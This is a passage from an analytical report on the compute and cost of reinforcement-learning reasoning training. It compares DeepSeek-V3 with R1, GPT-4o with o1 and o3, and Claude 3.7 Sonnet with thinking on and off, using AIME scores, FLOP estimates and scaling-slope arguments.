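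Part of the difference arises because the 8-FLOP rule leaves out the reference copy and attention. Including both, with the high estimate for attention, raises R1-Zero's utilisation to about 5%. In its study of R&D spending, Epoch AI assumes 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining, so R1-Zero is at the bottom of the RL range.

Most of the rest probably comes from generating text one token at a time, whereas a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel during pretraining. A chip can work on several rollouts at once, but DeepSeek had only 16 per chip (8,192 rollouts across 512 chips). The research firm SemiAnalysis says GRPO requires a lot of inference because the model has to write many answers to each question.

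DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours were spent. If rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, updating the model and running the reference copy would have taken about 10,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. Generation, waiting and other inefficiencies would account for the remaining 90%.

Chips could spend considerable time waiting in each round, because those that finish short rollouts early have less to do until the longest ones end. R1-Zero's run had 650 rounds of 8,192 rollouts, and each round took about 18 minutes on average. DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, a rollout of 4,000 tokens takes just over a minute, one of 32,768 takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22.

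To reduce this waste, DeepSeek had the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them, which shortened the time for the longest rollouts. It also ran the slow checks of answers and code alongside other work. But the system still ran generation, scoring and training in separate phases, and cleared the models out of the chips' memory after each one.

The FLOP share is the better one for comparing RL with pretraining on a plot of score against FLOP. The GPU-hour share is closer to what the RL cost DeepSeek, because the run occupied the chips whether or not they were busy.

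### How Epoch AI arrived at 20%

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The R1 preprint didn't give the number of questions per step or rollouts per question, so Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. It read the number of steps and the average rollout length from the preprint's graphs.

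| | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average rollout | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens (assumed) |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion |
| FLOP | $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Share of V3's pretraining | 19% | 0.4% |

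Epoch AI overestimated the rollouts per step by a factor of 128, but it underestimated the length of the run and probably the length of each rollout, so its final estimate was too high by a factor of about 50. Both columns use 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but Epoch AI reached that number differently, by allowing 4 for generation, including attention, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass during training.

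The mistake may have come from the term "batch size". In *DeepSeek-R1*, the training batch size is 512 rollouts, not 512 questions. If the 1,024 from the earlier work was also in rollouts, each step had only 16 questions, and multiplying 1,024 by 64 counted the rollouts twice. Epoch AI did warn that these two numbers were the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

The GPU-hours provide a separate check. At the chip speed that Epoch AI assumed, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could supply at most

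$$101{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (1.5 \times 10^{15}) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is less than the estimate even if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. Some versions of the H800 may be faster. At $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second the ceiling rises to about $7.3 \times 10^{23}$, but the estimate would then need utilisation of more than 80%, several times what DeepSeek achieved in pretraining.

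Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer than its FLOP estimate. It put R1-Zero's RL at about $1 million, five times DeepSeek's later figure of $202,000. The cost estimate was closer because two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI assumed about 50 times too many FLOP, but it also assumed the chips would be about as efficient as in pretraining, when they were about ten times less efficient. It had considered much lower utilisation and called it unrealistic. It also estimated about $1 million for all the training that turned V3 into R1, compared with DeepSeek's $294,000. Its broader conclusions, that the RL cost far less than pretraining and that DeepSeek wasn't hiding a huge training bill, fit the later figures well.

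A later Epoch AI article on how far reasoning training can scale repeats the estimate of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or "about 20%" of V3's pretraining compute. Both articles still had the old estimate in November 2025, two months after the Nature paper came out.

The error affects the later article's argument, which uses R1 as a possible baseline for o1. Epoch AI reasoned that growth in reasoning training could slow within about a year if it was less than three orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, which used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. R1's reasoning training was a little over two orders of magnitude below that level by the old estimate, and nearly four by the corrected one. If R1 is a fair guide to other early reasoning models, developers had much more room to scale up RL than Epoch AI thought. But R1 may not be a good guide, because o1 is probably a larger model, as Epoch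 AI notes.

### What the figures leave out

The 5.5% is the ratio of the compute recorded for two finished projects, and it excludes the compute DeepSeek used to learn how to do either of them.

DeepSeek says V3's total of $5.576 million covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis calls the pretraining cost "a very narrow portion of the total" and believes DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. It cites the development of V3's attention mechanism, which took a team several months as well as GPU time, as an example of what the $5.576 million omits. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

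R1's cost table is similarly narrow. It includes only H800 hours, so it leaves out DeepSeek's first trial of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia A100 chips. It also omits the early RL experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve AIME scores, and the attempts to use tree search and to reward individual steps of reasoning. Abandoned runs aren't listed either, so outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero worked the first time.

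Some of these experiments may have been as large as the main run. DeepSeek applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 rollouts per step. That model uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token, nearly as many as V3's 37 billion active parameters. If its rollouts were about as long as R1-Zero's, this experiment took more than 80% as many FLOP as R1-Zero's RL.

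The reported compute also excludes the internal version of R1 that helped to train V3, and neither paper reports how much compute that model took. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training may therefore understate the compute needed to reach its AIME score.

People did much of the remaining work. DeepSeek collected about 26,000 mathematics questions with checkable answers, along with questions in programming, science and logic. For 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites, the original test cases weren't public, so the team had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs to generate new ones, then filtered them using correct and incorrect submissions. DeepSeek doesn't report what it spent on this labour, its annotators or its research staff.

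Including all development costs would raise the totals for both V3 and R1, but it isn't clear whether the ratio between them would rise or fall. Research on reasoning could have been expensive relative to R1's $294,000 final run, but the research behind V3 may also have cost many times V3's $5.6 million. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for less than half of spending on R&D compute at the companies it studied, which include the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek's published figures are therefore a better estimate of what it costs to repeat a known training method than of what it costs to develop one.

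## GPT-4o to o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, solved about 10%. This is a bigger jump than the one from V3 to R1, but OpenAI has published much less than DeepSeek about how it achieved it. OpenAI hasn't named the pretrained model behind o1 or said how large the RL run was. It has, however, published charts of AIME accuracy against compute, and much of the debate about how well RL scales relies on them.

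### What each model scored

The main text of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports AIME scores of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1, with o1 averaging 11.1 of 15 problems in a single attempt. o1 reached 83% with majority voting over 64 samples, and 93% (13.9 problems) when OpenAI re-ranked 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function. OpenAI's claim that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States is based on the 93% score.

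The appendix to the same post has more exact figures, including some for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released that day:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Tables that give GPT-4o about 9% match the appendix's pass@1. The 12% in the main text matches neither appendix figure, and OpenAI doesn't explain it, but 9.3% and 12% differ by less than one problem in 30. The version of GPT-4o may also matter. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis report, that OpenAI has updated GPT-4o many times since its release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives 13.1% for the November 2024 version. o1 gained between 61 and 65 points, depending on which GPT-4o figure is used.

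Voting used 64 times the compute but raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, leaving it 61 points behind a single attempt by o1. GPT-4o's most common answer was seldom the right one.

The o1 scores also vary by version. In December 2024, OpenAI reported an AIME score of 79.2% for what it described as a new post-trained version of the o1 model it had released two weeks earlier, compared with 42.0% for o1-preview. The new o1 used an average of 60% fewer reasoning tokens per request than o1-preview, so further training seems to have raised the score without lengthening the reasoning. But OpenAI doesn't say that the 60% applies to AIME problems, and o1 may have used more tokens on those.

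OpenAI's scores for o3 come from two different models and several settings. In his live notes on the December 2024 preview, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a chart with o1-preview at 56.7%, o1 at 83.3% and o3 at 96.7%. The first two numbers are the majority-vote scores from September, so the 96.7%, or 29 problems out of 30, is probably a majority-vote score as well. OpenAI never released the previewed o3 in that form. According to ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 is a different model.

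OpenAI (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 exam with a Python interpreter, and warns against comparing this with the scores of models that had no tools. In a later chart that includes its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI gives o3 95.2% on the 2024 exam, again with tools. The figure most comparable to o1's 74% is probably the 92% in AI Stats' *o3*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site that marks the score as self-reported. This is a weak source, and it doesn't say whether o3 used tools. Its 98% for the 2025 exam is evidently the score with Python, but its 92% doesn't match the 2024 score with tools, so o3 probably got 92% without them. If so, o3 solved about five more problems out of 30 than o1.

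### Whether the pretrained model was the same

The evidence that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o is indirect. Patel and AJ write in passing that OpenAI "conducted RL on GPT-4o to get o1", without giving a source. Epoch AI more cautiously calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1. Both may be repeating the same industry belief, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. In its announcement, OpenAI compares o1 with GPT-4o throughout, but it would probably have used its main chat model for comparison whatever the base was.

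There is no public evidence that o1 was built on a different base model from GPT-4o, and it would have been natural for OpenAI to start from a strong model it already had. It's reasonable to treat the two models as sharing a base, though nobody outside the company can check.

The base model for o3 may have been GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as o3, and Epoch AI finds both candidates plausible. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, but OpenAI reports that it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. The released o3's gain is therefore about 44 points if measured from GPT-4.1 and about 80 if measured from GPT-4o.

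OpenAI doesn't say why GPT-4.1 does so much better than GPT-4o. Its pretraining may be better, or OpenAI may have trained it partly on solutions from a reasoning model, as DeepSeek did with V3. If it did train on such solutions, 44 points would understate the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4.1 also has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, a few months after students took the exam, so its training data could include the problems. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because GPT-4.5, which OpenAI describes as a large, compute-intensive model, scored only 36.7%.

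The Decoder reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed the December o3 preview's lead over o1 to the increased scale of reinforcement learning. That would fit a shared base model, but he could have said the same if OpenAI had changed the base and thought the change unimportant. According to ARC Prize, the released o3 also differs from the preview in accepting images as well as text.

| Pair | Main evidence | Confidence in a shared base |
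|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | DeepSeek states it | Very high |
| o1-preview and o1 | OpenAI calls o1-preview an early version of o1 | High |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Patel and AJ state it, and Epoch AI thinks it likely | Fairly high |
| GPT-4o and the December o3 | OpenAI credits more RL but doesn't name the base | Uncertain |
| GPT-4o and the released o3 | Epoch AI finds both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 plausible | Low |

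### OpenAI's charts of accuracy against compute

The September 2024 post includes two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME. The left plot shows accuracy against the compute used for RL, and each dot represents the model at a different point in training. The right plot shows accuracy against inference compute, which grows as the model thinks for longer. In both, the dots lie close to a rising straight line.

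The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such an axis means that

$$S = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

where $S$ is the score, $C$ is the compute, and $b$ is the number of percentage points gained each time compute grows tenfold. If $b$ is 15, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 15 points, and the next 15 points take another 90 units. Steady progress on the chart therefore requires exponentially growing compute. The line also can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, and it is presumably the middle of an S-curve.

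OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points to a later copy of the charts with relative values marked, which confirms that each plot covers a factor of about 100 in compute. Neither version gives absolute amounts.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether it held answer length fixed in the RL plot. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of the rise in that plot comes from extra inference compute. The gains in the inference plot also depend on RL, because o1 had to learn to use a long chain of thought.

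In April 2025, OpenAI's video announcing o3 showed another chart, which plots AIME scores for o1 and o3 against training compute. The final o3 has ten times as much compute as the final o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute they meant, but Epoch AI concludes that it is almost certainly RL compute alone, for two reasons. The earliest o1 checkpoint on the chart scores around 25% with about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little training in total would probably do very badly on AIME. Also, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, which makes little sense.

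Rough arithmetic supports the first reason. If o3 took $10^{25}$ FLOP in total, the earliest checkpoint would have used about $10^{21}$, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. This reading also fits OpenAI's written announcement, in which the company says it was "retracing the scaling path", this time in RL, and had added an order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning.

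o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could think for much longer. Longer thinking doesn't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI reports that o3 outperforms o1 at equal cost and latency in ChatGPT and scores higher on the 2025 AIME at every level of cost. If OpenAI also changed the base model, some of that advantage would come from the new base.

The chart shows the returns to additional RL, but it leaves out the first part of the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Its earliest checkpoint already scores about 25%, roughly twice GPT-4o's score, with a thousandth of o1's final RL compute. Either a tiny amount of RL produced that first gain, or something before the RL did. Supervised fine-tuning is a likely candidate, given how much it improved DeepSeek's base model, and Epoch AI describes o1's training as including fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

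### Ord's comparison of the two slopes

Ord noticed that the RL line in the September charts is only about half as steep as the inference line. A hundredfold increase in compute raised the score from roughly 33% to 66% on the RL plot and from roughly 20% to 80% on the inference plot. He found a similar slope for RL in the April chart, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

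The slope of each line gives the increase in compute that it would take to go from 20% to 80%:

| Chart | Rise in score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 20% to 80% | 100× | 30 | 100× |
| o1, RL compute | 33% to 66% | 100× | 16.5 | about 4,300× |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 26% to 88% | 10,000× | 15.5 | about 7,400× |

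Ord rounds the RL figure to 10,000, which is what it would be if the RL line were exactly half as steep. In that case the RL factor is always the square of the inference factor:

$$\text{RL increase} = (\text{inference increase})^2$$

A gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would then take 10,000 times the RL compute, and ten times the RL compute would give about the same gain as three times the inference compute, since $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The exact numbers depend on values read off a graph, but the RL line is much shallower than the inference line on any reasonable reading.

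Ord tested the threefold rule on other charts. In OpenAI's plots of score against tokens, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which fits the rule for ten times the RL. GPT-5 has a similar threefold advantage over o3 on a software engineering test and on GPQA Diamond. This comparison is weaker because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so Ord can say only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. The comparison between o1 and o3 also assumes that the base model didn't matter. If o3 came from GPT-4.1, better pretraining may explain some of the saving in tokens, and the returns to RL would be lower than Ord estimates.

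A shallow slope didn't make RL a bad investment, because RL started from such a small base. If RL takes a fraction $r$ of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}.$$

In Ord's example, RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, so a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Getting the same improvement from inference would require three times as many tokens in every answer, for as long as the model is in use. But at $r = 10\%$, the next tenfold increase adds about 82% to the total, and once RL has caught up with pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord argues that later gains therefore can't come from as little extra compute as the early ones did.

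Ord also tries to compare RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He uses an estimate from Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. He squares that to get a million times as much RL compute for one GPT-sized step, which he considers infeasible starting from late-2025 levels.

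The million is much less certain than the factor of 10,000. Ord calls it an educated guess. It combines the slopes from OpenAI's AIME charts with an exchange rate between training and inference that comes partly from Jones's work on board-game AI. It is also very sensitive to small errors, because the slopes act as exponents. If matching a hundredfold increase in training took only 300 times as much inference, the RL figure would fall from a million to 90,000.

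### Why the RL line might be shallower

Ord connects the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each rollout. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

This can't explain the slope by itself, as Ord accepted when a reader objected. Suppose RL always needs $k$ times as much compute as a more efficient method. Then

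$$S = a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log_{10}k) + b\log_{10}C.$$

The constant $k$ moves the line to the right but leaves its slope $b$ unchanged. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer rollouts would have that effect. Over R1-Zero's first 8,000 steps, its rollouts lengthened by roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$, the compute for the whole run grows as

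$$C \propto 1 + 2 + \dots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}.$$

A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against log compute is half what it would be if rollout length were constant. If rollout length grows as $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of steps, the slope falls by a factor of $k+1$.

On this account, the line is shallow partly because of how developers train, and they could make it steeper by limiting the length of rollouts. That might lower scores, since R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek raised its limit. The calculation also applies R1-Zero's pattern of growth to o1, for which OpenAI has published nothing similar.

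Two other possible causes are less clear-cut. The first is that as a model improves, more of its training problems become too easy to provide any signal. Harder problems would help, and pretraining also has diminishing returns, so it isn't obvious that RL's returns diminish faster. The second is a shortage of good problems. Early on, developers could multiply RL compute much more cheaply than they could write new questions, so models may have trained repeatedly on the same ones and gained less each time. If so, the slope should improve as developers spend more on questions.

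From these points, the reader who raised the objection guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. By the reader's estimate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would correspond to between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL, which is still expensive but far less than the million times implied by Ord's figures. Neither side has much data, because OpenAI's charts cover one exam and other leading companies generally keep their training curves confidential.

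RL and inference are also alternatives only up to a point. o1 gained 30 points for each tenfold increase in thinking, while GPT-4o with majority voting gained only about 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Voting is a cruder way to use compute than a longer chain of thought, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that steep gains from inference became available only after reasoning training. Ord similarly suggests that RL's most important legacy may be that it made longer chains of thought useful.

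### How large the RL runs were

OpenAI's charts show ratios, and the absolute size of the runs behind them remains unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one hint in a January 2025 essay, written after DeepSeek released R1. In the passage Epoch AI quotes, he said every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He expected companies to increase this spending quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

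Epoch AI isn't sure whether the two amounts describe real training runs or are illustrative. Amodei knows what Anthropic spends, but he was presumably guessing about OpenAI. His range fits DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1. How much compute the money would buy depends on the efficiency of the training. At the efficiency of V3's pretraining, $1 million would pay for about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but at the efficiency of R1-Zero's RL it would pay for a tenth of that.

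Epoch AI also guesses, without giving a calculation, that the early reasoning models in its comparison, including o1 and o3, most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. The figure is similar to its old estimate of 20% for R1, which was far too high. If the guess came from that estimate, the true increases may be much smaller.

If the guess is right that o3's RL took less than 20% of pretraining compute, and o1 had a tenth as much RL, then o1's share was below 2%, assuming the two base models took similar amounts of compute to pretrain. R1-Zero and R1 together took about 0.5% in FLOP, so a similar share for o1 would not be surprising.

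## Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off: how much is due to longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves about twice as many AIME problems with thinking on as with it off, and writes about 16 times as much text. Anthropic released the model in February 2025 and used RL to teach it to think at length, but let users switch the thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the switch gives "the very same model" more time and does not select a different one. The two modes therefore share all their training, so any difference in score must come from what the model does while answering. Comparisons of V3 with R1 and of GPT-4o with o1 are less clean.

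### Scores in the two modes

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, publishes the fullest set of results on its *AIME* page. The page pools the 2024 and 2025 exams into 60 problems and averages eight runs per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.3% of the problems with thinking off, using 1,660 tokens on each, and 44.6% with thinking on, using 26,500. At Anthropic's price of $15 per million output tokens, thinking raised the cost of an answer from about 2.5 cents to 40 cents. The average wait rose from 19 seconds to five minutes.

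Anthropic's own scores with thinking on are higher, at 61.3% and 80.0% on AIME 2024 (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude*). The 80.0% comes from parallel extended thinking with a 64,000-token budget, in which the model makes many attempts and a learned scoring model picks one (*Budget for Reasoning to the Token*), so only the 61.3% is comparable to other models' pass@1. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separately found 60.0% with thinking and 30.0% without. Those scores are exactly 18 and 9 problems out of 30, which suggests the model attempted each problem only once, and that would make the result noisier.

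Vals AI's inclusion of the 2025 exam can't easily explain the whole gap between its 44.6% and Anthropic's 61.3%. For that, the model would have had to solve 61.3% of the 2024 problems but only 28% of the 2025 ones in Vals AI's runs. Settings probably matter too, since Vals AI (2025) applied the same token limits to all reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* shows a similar rise from the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test has 45 problems from three practice exams written by students in an olympiad training programme. Epoch AI lists 8% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, presumably with thinking on. The table adds the 16.0% that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME 2024.

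| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.0% | 22.3% | 44.6% |
| Tokens per problem on those exams | 705 | 1,660 | 26,500 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | – | 58% |

Developers can also set a thinking budget of up to 128,000 tokens, though the model usually stops before reaching the limit. Anthropic found that AIME 2024 accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Epoch AI ran the model at three budgets, including 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and also found that larger budgets tended to bring larger gains.

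Going from thinking off to thinking on in Vals AI's runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 18 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. On OpenAI's chart of accuracy against inference compute, o1 gained about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Anthropic says in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that it optimized its reasoning models "somewhat less" for competition problems, which may be one reason Claude gained less.

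### Epoch AI's even split

Epoch AI used the Claude models to estimate how much of the improvement came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. It treated the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the effect of training, and the step from thinking off to thinking on as the effect of length. It measured both as compute-equivalent gains, which multiply:

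$$\text{CEG}_{\text{total}} = \text{CEG}_{\text{training}} \times \text{CEG}_{\text{thinking}}$$

Dividing the total gain by the gain with thinking off gives the part due to thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. If the total gain were 10, about Epoch AI's central estimate, each part would be about 3.2, since the two multiply to give the total.

Vals AI's scores give almost the same answer. On a simple S-curve, the log-odds of solving a problem, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$, rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each step's share of the total CEG, measured on a log scale, equals its share of the rise in log-odds, whatever the slope of the curve. The log-odds rise by 0.95 from 10.0% to 22.3% and by 1.03 from 22.3% to 44.6%, a split of 48% to 52%. In percentage points, however, thinking accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain (22.3 of 34.6 points). The nearly equal split is therefore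 partly a result of the scale, because an S-curve is flat near the bottom and climbing from 10% to 22% takes a large increase in compute.

Epoch AI's estimate of the gain from reasoning training rests on a weak assumption, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI bases this on Anthropic's description of the thinking-off mode as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and admits that the inference is speculative. An upgrade could include new pretraining. Vals AI lists the newer model's training cutoff as October 2024, the month Anthropic released the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the comparison. The newer model was therefore probably trained on more recent text, and some of the gain that Epoch AI credits to reasoning training may come from pretraining.

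The half of the gain attributed to training also includes some effect from longer answers. Epoch AI found that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning thinking on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Vals AI's ratios are 2.4 and 16. If the same proportional increase in tokens raised scores as much between the two models as between the two modes, length would explain about a third of the gain from the predecessor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. Training's share of the total gain would then fall from about a half to about a third. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two modes.

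### Later models with a thinking switch

Vals AI has since tested other models in both modes on the same 60 problems, including DeepSeek V3.2, an open model.

| Model | Thinking off | Tokens | Thinking on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3% | 1,660 | 44.6% | 26,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5% | 1,560 | 76.3% | 19,810 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 1,310 | 95.4% | 17,740 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 3,420 | 84.6% | 11,420 |
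| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 49.8% | 17,530 | 51.5% | 16,900 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 20 points higher with thinking on, using only 3.3 times as many tokens. Vals AI doesn't state that the model's two modes share the same weights, so this evidence is weaker than that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic says so explicitly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 17,000 tokens and scored about the same in both modes, apparently because it did its long working in the ordinary answer when thinking was off.

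Thinking-off scores rose sharply from one model to the next without longer answers. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off used a twentieth as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and scored 32 points higher. The original DeepSeek-V3 scored 27.5% with 3,740 tokens, while V3.2 scored 64.8% with slightly fewer. Better pretraining could explain this, as could exposure to the problems, since both exams were public before the later models came out. Reasoning training could also have improved the short answers, as it did when DeepSeek trained V3 on data from an early R1. A model with thinking off is therefore a poor substitute for one that never had reasoning training, and the difference between its scores with thinking on and off can understate what that training contributed.

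### Giving ordinary models as many tokens

The opposite control gives a model without reasoning training as many tokens as a reasoning model uses. Majority voting is the easiest way to do this. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers took about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but barely improved GPT-4o's score.

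On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 16.0% to 26.7%, or from about five problems to eight, but added only four points for GPT-4o. Vals AI measured 705 tokens per answer, so 64 answers take about 45,000 tokens. That is 1.7 times what Claude 3.7 Sonnet used with thinking on, yet the voting score was less than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on that exam.

DeepSeek explains that the attempts are independent, so none can build on or correct another. More votes only make the model's most likely answer win more reliably, whereas a longer chain of thought can change which answer is most likely.

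Voting can work very well for models that have learned to reason at length. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on R1's 800,000 training examples, and voting over 64 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 55.5% to 83.3%. R1's own score rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. The small gains for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore due to the models rather than to voting.

Voting also spreads the tokens over many short attempts instead of one long solution. Some ordinary chat models write long solutions, so their results on Vals AI's 60 problems allow a closer comparison. The last column below estimates how many points the extra tokens would add at o1's rate of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute.

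| Pair | Tokens per problem | Score | Gain | Gain expected from the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) to o1 | 1,310 to 11,080 | 14.0% to 71.5% | 57 points | 28 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 3,740 to 9,980 | 27.5% to 74.0% | 46 points | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1 to o3 | 6,360 to 7,610 | 39.6% to 85.3% | 46 points | 2 points |

o3 used only 20% more tokens than GPT-4.1, its possible base, and solved more than twice as many problems. Length explains almost none of that gap. It could explain up to half of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, though o1's rate is probably too generous for a model that hasn't learned to use long answers. The averages also need some caution. A few answers that repeat themselves until they hit the limit would make GPT-4.1 look wordier than it usually is.

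### Why the two causes don't add up

The ideal experiment would have four scores, for a model with and without reasoning training, each writing short and long answers. The Claude models come close on AIME 2024 if voting stands in for long answers from the older model:

| | One short answer | Many more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% (64 votes) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 60.0% (thinking on) |

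The newer model's training raised the score by 14 points with short answers, and extra tokens raised the older model's score by about 11 points. If the two effects were additive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score about 41% with thinking on. It scored 60%, and the other 19 points appear only when a model has both the training and the extra tokens.

There is no neutral way to assign those 19 points. Length accounts for 30 of the 44 points (68%) if training is counted first, and 11 points (24%) if length is counted first. Using log-odds narrows the range to between 31% and 61%. Epoch AI's even split counts training first, which credits length with all of the gain that training and longer answers produce only in combination.

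These numbers are rough, because they come from different teams' runs on 30 problems and the two Claude models may differ in pretraining. Voting may also give a higher or lower score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get from a single 26,000-token solution. Raising the token limit wouldn't produce a solution that long, since the model normally stops after about 700 tokens. Forcing it to write more might not help either, judging by the small models that fell into repetition in DeepSeek's early experiments.

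RL trains a model both to write long solutions and to benefit from them. The gains from RL also depend on how long the solutions can be, since R1-Zero's score jumped during training when DeepSeek raised its length limit. Longer answers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 11 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about 30, so any estimate of the effect of length has to specify the model.

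## Models with larger reinforcement-learning budgets, and what the extra compute bought

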